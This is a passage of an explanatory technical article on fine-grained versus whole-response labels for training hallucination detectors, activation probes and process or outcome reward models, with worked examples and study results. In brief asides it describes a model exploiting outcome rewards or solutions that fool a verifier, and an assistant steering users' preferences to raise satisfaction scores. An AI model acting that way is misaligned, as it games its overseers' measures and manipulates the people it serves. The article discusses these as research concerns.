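# Token-level versus response-level labels for training detectors and reward models

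## What is labelled, what is predicted and how the scores are used

A detector is a classifier that flags faults in a language model's output, such as a wrong date, an invalid step in a proof or advice that could hurt someone. A reward model scores the quality of an output, and developers use the score to choose among several outputs or to train another model. Both learn from labels, which are judgments of example outputs made by people and, increasingly, by other AI models. A response-level label is one judgment of a whole output, for instance that it is correct, harmful or better than another output. A fine-grained label is a judgment of part of an output, such as a sentence, a reasoning step, a marked stretch of text (a span) or a single token, which is the word or word piece that a language model reads and writes.

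Researchers disagree over which labels are worth collecting. Some favour fine-grained labels, which show where each fault lies. Others favour collecting only response-level labels, then training and scoring on whole responses. A third group also favours response-level labels, but with a training method that derives local scores from them.

### One wrong year

Suppose a user asks about the first cloned cat and a language model answers: "The first cloned cat was CC. She was born in 2002 in College Station, Texas. Her genetic donor was a cat called Rainbow." Only the year is wrong. CC was born on December 22, 2001, according to Texas A&M University's *CVM Researchers First to Clone Cat*.

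If each word and punctuation mark is one token, except the year, which splits into "20" and "02", the answer has 28 tokens. The unit that the annotator judges determines how much of that text is suspect.

| Unit | Label | Tokens inside the faulty unit |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The answer contains an error | 28 |
| Sentence | Correct, error, correct | 12 |
| Span | "born in 2002" is an error | 4 |
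| Token | "02" is an error | 1 |

Even the span is too wide, because the correct year also starts with "20". *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study of hallucinations (plausible-sounding but false statements), makes the same point about its own data, also using the phrase "born in 2002".

Token-level labels are often copied from labels on larger units of text, so they are only as precise as those original labels. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a critic model to mark fragments of text as hallucinated, then converts those marks into a 0 or a 1 for every token. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) trained a token-level detector partly on a dataset that had only sentence labels, so they marked every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In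 the cat example, this rule would mark "College Station, Texas" as false along with the year.

### How a label trains a model

Many detectors are probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each token. Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has already computed those vectors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a language model used as the monitor.

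The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activation vector $h_i$ at token $i$ by a learned weight vector $w$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the result through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that token $i$ belongs to a fault. Training compares it with the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, by means of the binary cross-entropy loss:

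$$\ell(p, y) = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

If the label on "02" is 1, the loss is about 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. The training algorithm adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the average loss.

A reward model is usually a full language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. The most common type learns from preferences (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt $x$ and chooses one, $y_c$, over the other, $y_r$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. A preference is a response-level label, so if the annotator rejects the answer about CC because of the year, the data doesn't include that reason.

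Where a task has a right answer, correctness can replace preference. Outcome supervision means training on a judgment of the final result only, and an outcome reward model (ORM) is a reward model that learns in this way to give one score to a whole solution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write its loss over a dataset $D$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f(x),\, y\big)$$

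where $x$ is now the question together with the full written reasoning, $y$ is 1 if the final answer is right, and $f(x)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that it is. The convention is the reverse of the detector's: a 1 now marks success.

Process supervision means training on a judgment of each intermediate step, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. With $x_{1:t}$ for the question and the first $t$ steps, and $z_t$ for the label on step $t$, Lee and colleagues give the loss

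$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,z)\in D}\;\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \ell\big(f(x_{1:t}),\, z_t\big)$$

The inner sum stops at $T'$, which is the first wrong step, or the last step if all are right. This cut-off reflects a common assumption that every step after a wrong one is also wrong. If the three sentences about CC counted as steps, $T'$ would be 2 and the true sentence about Rainbow would be left out of the loss. The assumption fits a derivation, where each line depends on the one before, much better than a list of facts.

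### Three separate choices

Anyone who builds a detector or a reward model has to choose which unit annotators label, which unit the model makes predictions for, and which unit the scores are used at. People often confuse these choices. For example, "token-level detector" can mean a model trained on token-level labels or any model that outputs a number for each token.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) is an early case in which the unit of prediction differs from the units of labelling and use. The researchers, at OpenAI, used GPT-3 family models to train verifiers, the forerunners of today's ORMs. They labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, but the verifier made a prediction after every token. At test time, they used its scores to rank 100 complete solutions. They also trained a second verifier on the same labels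 that predicted only once, after the last token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up ahead, and it overfitted less.

Lambert treats this design as the standard form of an ORM. The training code copies the outcome label onto every token of the solution and averages the cross-entropy over those tokens. In the answer about CC, the token "Rainbow" would get the target 0, for incorrect, because the answer as a whole failed, even though nobody has judged the name itself to be wrong.

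In *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) similarly trained a detector to score every token, using labels from GPT-4.1 that marked whole answers as correct or incorrect. The method selects roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens in each answer. Training raises these tokens' scores if the answer is hallucinated and lowers them if it is correct. For the 28 tokens about CC, the method would select three, but the labels don't ensure that "02" is among them.

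Obeso and colleagues label entities, such as names, dates and citations. Each token inherits the label of its entity, and in evaluation an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Because an annotated span can be longer than the error, they add a second term to the loss that depends only on the highest-scoring token in each span. That term does not penalize the probe for a low score on "born" as long as "02" scores high. Furumai and colleagues train on token-level labels and produce a score for the whole answer as one of the outputs, which is the opposite direction from Niu and colleagues.

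| System | Unit of the original label | Unit of prediction | Unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Whole solution | Token | Whole solution |
| Niu and colleagues | Whole answer | Token | Whole answer |
| Obeso and colleagues | Entity span | Token | Token or entity |
| Furumai and colleagues | Span or sentence | Token | Token or whole answer |
| Lee and colleagues, PRM | Step | Step | Whole solution |

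All four token-scoring systems in the table produce the same kind of output, so a reader cannot tell from a heatmap of token scores whether anyone marked errors inside a response.

### From many scores to one

An aggregation rule turns many local scores into one. Suppose a detector gives "02" a score of 0.9 and each of the other 27 tokens 0.05. The answer is flagged if the rule takes the maximum, 0.9, but passes if it takes the mean, 0.08. Using only the last token gives 0.05, the score of the full stop after "Rainbow".

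A high score is good for reward models, so they use the minimum where detectors use the maximum. If a PRM scored the three sentences 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, the minimum would be 0.10, the product 0.09, the mean 0.67 and the last step 0.95. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines the minimum, the mean and the last step as alternatives. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that output probabilities of correctness and the minimum for those that output scores on other scales. The product falls with every step added, so twenty steps at 0.95 each give 0.36.

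How much the choice of aggregation method matters seems to depend on the task. Lee and colleagues tried the minimum, mean, product and last step for their PRMs and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. McKenzie and colleagues found a clearer pattern among probes for high-stakes conversations, those where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Probes that used only the last token did consistently badly, and the best ones averaged over all the tokens, either equally or with more weight on some. This result is weak evidence about how to aggregate scores for factual errors, because whether a conversation is high-stakes tends to depend on all of it, while an error such as a wrong year is in one place.

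Token scores can also be aggregated during training, which lets a response-level label affect how individual tokens are scored. The loss compares the aggregated score with the response's label, and the correction passes back through the aggregation rule to the tokens. A mean spreads the correction over all of them, while a maximum sends it only to the highest-scoring one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that averaging has the benefit of keeping the separate token scores available as a heatmap.

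### Measuring a detector

Papers on detectors often report four measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real faults. Recall is the share of real faults that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only when both are high. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking.

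Precision, recall and F1 require a threshold above which a score counts as a flag, but AUC does not. All four depend on the unit being scored, such as a token, sentence or response. Suppose a detector flags only the token "02" in "born in 2002", and the label for that phrase is copied to each of its four tokens. Measured by token, the detector's precision is 1, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. Measured by sentence or by response, its F1 is 1. Figures for different units are therefore not comparable, even when they come from the same detector on the same text. Agreement between annotators, which researchers often correct for chance, also depends on the unit.

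### Choosing outputs and training on scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N: sample $N$ outputs for the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In symbols, the chosen output is number

$$i^\star = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} f(x^{(i)})$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the prompt with the $i$-th output. The language model itself does not change. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as $N$ grew to 400 and then began to fall, which they put down to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that fools the verifier. More recent tests stay below that point; *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) averages accuracy over values of $N$ from 8 to 128 and takes the score of the last step as the score of the response. Best-of-N needs only a ranking of complete outputs, so a PRM's step scores count here only through the single number that aggregation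 makes of them.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. Lambert describes the basic loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A frozen copy of the original model computes how likely it would have been to write the same text, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty if the policy has drifted too far from it. The algorithm then updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ and the loop starts again with fresh responses. The update has the form

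$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(u_t \mid c_t)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $u_t$ is the token written at position $t$, $c_t$ is the text before it, and $p_\theta(u_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that token. The number $A_t$ expresses how good the choice was, usually relative to an average. A positive value makes the token more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $A_t$; group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, compares several responses to the same prompt.

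If the only reward is one score for the whole response, the simplest algorithms give every token the same $A_t$. A below-average score for the answer about CC then makes all 28 tokens less likely, including correct ones such as "Rainbow" and "Texas" as well as the incorrect "02". Over many samples, the effect on the correct tokens can cancel out because they also appear in answers with the right year. Credit assignment means working out which parts of an output caused its success or failure. A dense reward, which arrives at many points within the output, does part of the credit assignment in advance. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example called Math-Shepherd, which scored each step of a mathematical solution and passed those scores to the reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards.

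## The case for labelling each step or span

If the answer about CC gets only one score, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm makes "Rainbow" less likely along with "02". Supporters of fine-grained labels would ask the annotator to mark the year, so that neither the reward model nor the algorithm has to infer where the error is. They add that people can interpret such feedback more easily, and that labels on each step don't reward a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

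The best-known evidence for labelling each step comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that compared step labels with outcome labels in mathematics. More recently, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that localized feedback makes credit assignment more precise, though it also describes step labels as costly, and as hard to define when the correctness of an intermediate step is ambiguous.

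### What the location adds

PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, includes a model's 16-step solution for finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model answered 320,000, but the correct answer is 40,000. The annotator accepted the first two steps and rejected the third, which factorizes 200,000 as $2^9 \cdot 5^4$ instead of $2^6 \cdot 5^5$. Everything the solution states about 20! is correct, and so is the final multiplication. A response-level label would record only that the solution is wrong.

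A reward model trained on response-level labels can learn that a particular step is bad, but only indirectly. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalizes this. Under outcome supervision, the training data includes every reasoning step but no step labels, so any test of whether a step was correct has to rely on a difference in results between solutions where it was right and those where it was wrong. That takes many solutions, whereas an annotator who marks the step provides the same information immediately.

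Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose a solution has 10 steps and the label names the first wrong step or records that there is none. If all 11 possible labels are equally likely, each carries $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. A single label of right or wrong for the whole solution carries at most 1 bit.

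Those are upper limits, and the real figures depend on how often the model fails. Let $q$ be the share of solutions that contain an error, and assume that the first error is equally likely to fall on any of the 10 steps. The information in a first-error label is then

$$H_{\text{first}} = H(q) + q \log_2 10, \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The term $H(q)$ is what a right-or-wrong label would give, and $q \log_2 10$ is what the location adds.

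| Share of solutions with an error | Right-or-wrong label | First-error label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.66 bits |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 3.44 bits |

The advantage is therefore largest on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Lightman and colleagues make the same argument, noting that most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so labelling another one "wrong" adds little information. Marking where the error occurs helps much less on easy problems, because there is seldom an error to mark.

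The calculation is a limited guide to training. It counts the information a label could convey if it were accurate, so a label on the wrong step counts for as many bits as one on the right step. It also doesn't measure how much of that information a reward model learns.

A first-error label is a compromise that records less than a separate judgment of each step. Ten separate judgments of ten steps could carry up to 10 bits, and in the problem about 20!, separate judgments would have recorded that steps 4 to 14 are all true. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the first-error label adds only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also keeps the annotators' work similar for both kinds of label, because a person without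 an answer key has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A program that checks final answers would label this solution correct, and an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on that label would learn to score the crossing-out highly. An annotator who judged each step would mark the crossing-out as wrong.

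Current models still make reasoning errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right final answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, which checking only the final answer would have missed. These errors may not matter much to someone who needs only the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that outcome labels are an efficient way to get right final answers, but that step labels help when the reasoning has to be right too.

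Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is safer. They expect it to produce reasoning that people can follow, because it rewards a chain of reasoning that people have endorsed. Outcome supervision uses results as a stand-in for good behaviour, and a model may learn to exploit the difference. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the study, adds that safer methods sometimes reduce performance, and that this loss, known as an alignment tax, discourages developers from adopting them. OpenAI described the tax for process supervision as negative, "at least in the math domain", because the method gave better results.

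A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the announcement objected that the experiments are about capabilities and relate to safety only by analogy. The objection is fair, because Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The study therefore provides no evidence about how step rewards would change a model's reasoning.

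### PRM800K and the large comparison

The study used MATH, a set of difficult problems whose final answers a program can check. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4 base model to write solutions with one step per line. Annotators rated a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but didn't advance the solution, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one way of reaching it. To qualify for the main phase, they had to label 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

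For most of the dataset, the researchers picked convincing wrong solutions, which the current PRM scored highly despite their incorrect final answers. They did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end in the correct answer, as Lightman and colleagues report in the conference version. Step labels suit this selection especially well because the answer check has already shown that these solutions are wrong. A person who judged one as a whole would add no information, while locating the first error can add up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits in a solution of 10 steps.

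The process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step is correct after reading the step's last token. Its score for a whole solution is the product of the step scores, which the researchers interpret as the probability that every step is correct. They counted neutral steps as correct. Using the minimum step score instead of the product, or counting neutral steps as incorrect, changed the main result by less than one percentage point.

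The ORM followed the design of Cobbe and colleagues. It was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, labelled by the answer check, and its prediction at the last token was used as the solution's score.

The researchers tested the reward models on 500 MATH problems kept out of training. The model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems and the ORM for 72.4%, while majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, reached 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM grew as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM did slightly worse with more solutions, apparently because it scored some of the extra wrong ones too highly, while the PRM did not get worse.

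These figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM should have benefited from having over ten times as many, and the PRM from having solutions chosen to expose its own mistakes. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions alone would also have been unfair, since nearly all of them were wrong. The researchers tried adding randomly sampled solutions to that set, but the ORM did not improve. The answer check used to label the ORM's solutions also marks a solution as correct when wrong reasoning reaches the right answer. Some of the ORM's disadvantage may therefore come from bad labels that a person reading whole solutions carefully would have avoided.

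### The same comparison on identical solutions

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less compute. Human labels for every condition would have cost too much, so the large PRM took the annotators' place. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained three kinds of reward model on exactly the same solutions:

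| Reward model | Label on each solution | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | Correctness of each step up to the first error | Large PRM |
| ORM | Correct only if every step is correct | Large PRM |
| ORM | Correct if the final answer is right | Answer check |

The large PRM labelled a step as wrong if it assigned more than a 20% probability to the negative label. The PRM trained on these labels and the first ORM therefore learned from the same model's assessments of the same solutions, and differed only in whether their labels included the location of the error. The two ORMs differ in how they treat right answers with wrong reasoning.

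When the reward models picked from 500 solutions per problem, the PRM did best at every training set size. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of the ORM trained on answer checks. So mislabelling solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning harms an ORM, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, and knowing where the error is also helps. This is the strongest result in the study, and all three models were scored only on the final answers of the solutions they picked.

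The experiment holds the number of labelled solutions equal, but not the cost of labelling them. Its labels also came from a model, whose judgments may be more consistent than people's and easier for a similar model to learn.

Lightman and colleagues used the same setup to test active learning, which means labelling the examples expected to teach the model most. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem, used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem, and selected from those. Four fifths of the selection were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring solutions that remained. From the slopes of the fitted lines, they estimated that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. This estimate compares two ways of collecting step labels and does not measure an advantage over outcome supervision.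 The largest actively selected training set did slightly worse than the trend predicted, and retraining the small PRM between rounds was unstable and brought no gain.

### New exam questions

The researchers also tested the large reward models on exams released after they assembled the pretraining data. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
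|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

AP exams are American school exams at university entry level, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. The PRM led on all of them, while the ORM did worse than majority voting on the three AP exams. However, the tests had few questions, and the 17.8-point gap in calculus is a difference of eight questions. The two reward models are the same as in the large comparison, so their training data differed here too. Although chemistry and physics were new subjects for the reward models, the questions still require step-by-step reasoning towards an answer that a program can check.

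### How the result has held up

Later work supports the claim that human step labels teach a model to find errors, but gives less support to the claim that they help it choose answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRM800K and compared it with similar models trained on automatic labels. They tested the models on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. The model trained on human labels had an average F1 of 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the model trained on labels from a language model acting as judge. Labelling each step by sampling continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer gave 40.1. The model trained on human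 labels scored highest with less than a third as many training examples, even on olympiad problems much harder than those in MATH.

The order changed when the same models picked the best of eight solutions. The model trained on PRM800K averaged 64.9% across seven benchmarks, below the model trained on continuation-based labels (65.9%) and majority voting (66.2%). One possible reason is the small number of solutions, since the PRM's lead over majority voting in the original study grew with that number. Another is that PRM800K contains mistakes by a GPT-4 model, while the solutions in this test came from a newer Qwen model that may make different ones.

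First-error labels are a problem for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer and often correct their own mistakes. The first error therefore need not spoil the steps after it. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how steps depend on one another in reasoning written by models such as DeepSeek-R1, and had another language model judge whether each step was valid. They found that reasoning models did not use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer, and that most wrong steps did not lead to a wrong answer. A PRM that multiplies its step scores would mark down a solution even for a mistake that the model later corrected. Annotators of such text would have to record both where an error first appeared and whether the model corrected it.

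### Error spans in long answers

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applies local labels to ordinary prose, which has no numbered steps and can fail in several unrelated ways. Annotators read answers to factual questions alongside Wikipedia passages and marked the faulty spans. The researchers grouped the faults into three types and trained a separate reward model for each, with each model scoring a different unit of text.

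| Error type | Unit | Reward model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | Any number | 0.3 |

A sub-sentence is a part of a sentence between commas or semicolons. Wu and colleagues chose these units because annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of a span. For the first two error types, a unit counted as faulty if a marked span of that type overlapped it, so the reward models learned from somewhat wider labels than the annotators had drawn. Missing information has no location within an answer, so it gets a response-level label.

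During reinforcement learning, the outputs of the three models combine into a reward $r_t$ for each token:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(u_t \mid c_t)}{p_{\text{init}}(u_t \mid c_t)}$$

Here $k$ is the error type, $L_k$ is the number of units of that type in the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token of unit $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each reward arrives at the end of its unit. $R_k$ is the reward model's output and $w_k$ is its weight. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the original model $p_{\text{init}}$, with strength $\beta$.

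In the answer about CC, the full stop after "Texas" ends both a sub-sentence and a sentence. If the reward models judge the text correctly, that token gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the false year, a total of −0.2 before the penalty. The full stop after the true sentence about Rainbow gets +0.8, plus or minus an amount for completeness. An ordinary preference reward would give the first full stop nothing and the last a single score for the entire answer. The local reward still comes eight tokens after "02", so the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to pass it back to the earlier tokens, but over a much shorter distance than if the reward came at the end of a long answer.

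### Detoxification: one classifier, more queries

Wu and colleagues first tested dense rewards on toxic language. They trained GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, to continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. The reward came from Perspective, an existing classifier that gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. In one condition it scored only the finished text, and the reward was 1 minus its score. In the other it scored the text again after every sentence, and the reward for sentence $j$ was the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused:

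$$r_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

where $P$ is Perspective's score for the sentences so far. A sentence that raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6 gets −0.5, and a harmless sentence after it that leaves the score at 0.6 gets 0.

Average toxicity fell to 0.081 with sentence rewards, compared with 0.130 with the single reward and 0.192 for the original model. These averages use the most toxic of four samples for each prompt. The text was also more fluent by the researchers' measure, and toxicity fell faster during training.

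The experiment did not compare two kinds of label, however. Both conditions used the same classifier, and nobody labelled any sentences for it. When the sentence rewards are added up, every score except the first and the last cancels out:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j = P(\text{empty text}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

This equals the whole-text reward up to a constant, so the two conditions differ only in how early the model receives each part of the reward. The result is good evidence that dense rewards make credit assignment easier, at least for texts of up to 48 tokens. It also supports collecting only response-level labels, because a classifier of whole texts can supply dense rewards if it also works on unfinished ones.

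The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers tuned each condition separately, and the single-reward condition ended up with a drift penalty three times as strong. They found that a stronger penalty generally leaves more toxicity. They also used Perspective for the final scoring, so part of the improvement could come from fitting that classifier.

### Question answering: several changes at once

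The second experiment did use new human labels. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, another small model, on 1,000 written answers and collected feedback on its answers to about 2,850 more questions. The same group of annotators also compared pairs of answers to the same questions, for training an ordinary preference reward model. Each task took about six minutes per question.

Human judges then assessed 200 test answers from each system. The model trained with fine-grained rewards made fewer factual and relevance errors than the one trained with preference rewards. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The gap in overall quality was narrower, with 30.5% of the fine-grained model's answers rated better and 24.5% rated worse. Chance could easily produce that difference of 61 answers to 49, but the preference-trained model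 still did not win on overall quality, which it had been trained for.

It is hard to tell why the fine-grained system did better, because it differed from the preference system in two ways. It had local rewards, and it used three reward models with a specific criterion each instead of one model with a general criterion. Wu and colleagues did not test three reward models that covered the same error types but scored the whole answer, which would have been an informative control. They did remove each reward model in turn and found, for example, that without the relevance model the answers grew from about 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied text from the passages. This confirms that the separate error types matter, but it doesn't show how much the smaller units contributed.

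The completeness reward model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the preference reward model. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that judging long answers as a whole is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for a specific fault. But the completeness model also gives a single score to a whole answer and learns from pairs, so smaller units cannot explain its higher accuracy. The two models were also tested on different kinds of pairs. The preference pairs record people's choices, while a program built the completeness pairs by comparing how much of the relevant information each answer covered, which is probably a more consistent criterion. The figures do support asking annotators about one kind of fault at a time, but a developer can do that with response-level labels too.

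## The case for labelling only the whole response

Supporters of response-level labels accept that a step or span label usually carries more information than a judgment of the whole response, but they argue that developers can often do without it. If a user needs a correct result, judging the result covers what matters, and a program can sometimes do that at almost no cost. Some faults also have no particular location, so an annotator who has to mark one can only guess where it belongs.

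### Results that a program can check

Someone who asks for a program to sort a list needs it to sort correctly, so if the program passes a thorough set of tests, an annotator's opinion of each line adds little. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. A developer can reward a model for layouts that use little power and space, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. In general, they advise using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

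Judging only the result also leaves a model free to use methods that annotators wouldn't have thought of. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates example solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. A program compared each final answer with a reference answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward concerned only the format of the response. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so response-level labels can be enough to produce strong mathematical reasoning.

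Results can also serve as labels outside mathematics and programming. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast real events and uses what later happened as the label. These labels are available only after the outcome is known, but nobody has to judge the reasoning behind a forecast.

Programs can check some intermediate steps as well. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each step is an operation with declared input and output types, and a program checks that the step matches them. This check needs no step labels, but it can't be applied to ordinary arguments, because their sentences have no declared types.

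A measure of success can also be reliable in most cases and still reward the wrong thing. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action when it happened, a later change in their preferences would not affect the reward for that action, so training would not encourage the assistant to change them. This is an argument for process supervision wherever a model can influence the people or systems that judge its results.

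### Faults without a location

Suppose the user had asked whether the first cloned cat looked like her donor. With the year corrected, every token in the three sentences about CC would be correct, but the answer would still fail because it doesn't mention that her coat was different. Wu and colleagues labelled missing information at the level of the whole response, even though the rest of their system used smaller units.

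Other faults come from how parts of a response fit together. If a model writes a timetable with two meetings in the same room at the same hour, changing either entry would fix the conflict. An annotator could mark the first entry, the second or both, and a detector trained on these marks would learn an arbitrary convention. Labelling the whole timetable as containing a conflict avoids this problem.

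Harm can also arise from an exchange as a whole. A user might ask when a colleague leaves work, which route she takes home and what car she drives. Each answer could be harmless in another conversation, but together they would help someone follow her. Even a label on each response is too narrow here, and the annotator has to judge the whole conversation. That may be difficult. Uesato and colleagues point out that innocuous-looking decisions can add up to large effects and that people may fail to notice them.

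Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe as a whole, including the reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek's deployed service also sends some conversations to another language model, which lists the safety standards that the response violates. A response-level label can therefore record what kind of fault occurred without recording where.

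These examples don't count against fine-grained labels for faults that do have a location, such as a wrong year. A developer can use both.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much worse a model performs when it learns only from final answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contains a mistake. Human annotators estimated trace error from 200 correctly answered problems for each system.

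For the process condition, the researchers fine-tuned the model on solutions written by people. For the outcome condition, they gave it five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then fine-tuned it on the solutions with the right final answer and repeated the cycle for a total of five rounds. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model's scores determined the answer.

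| Training of the language model | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

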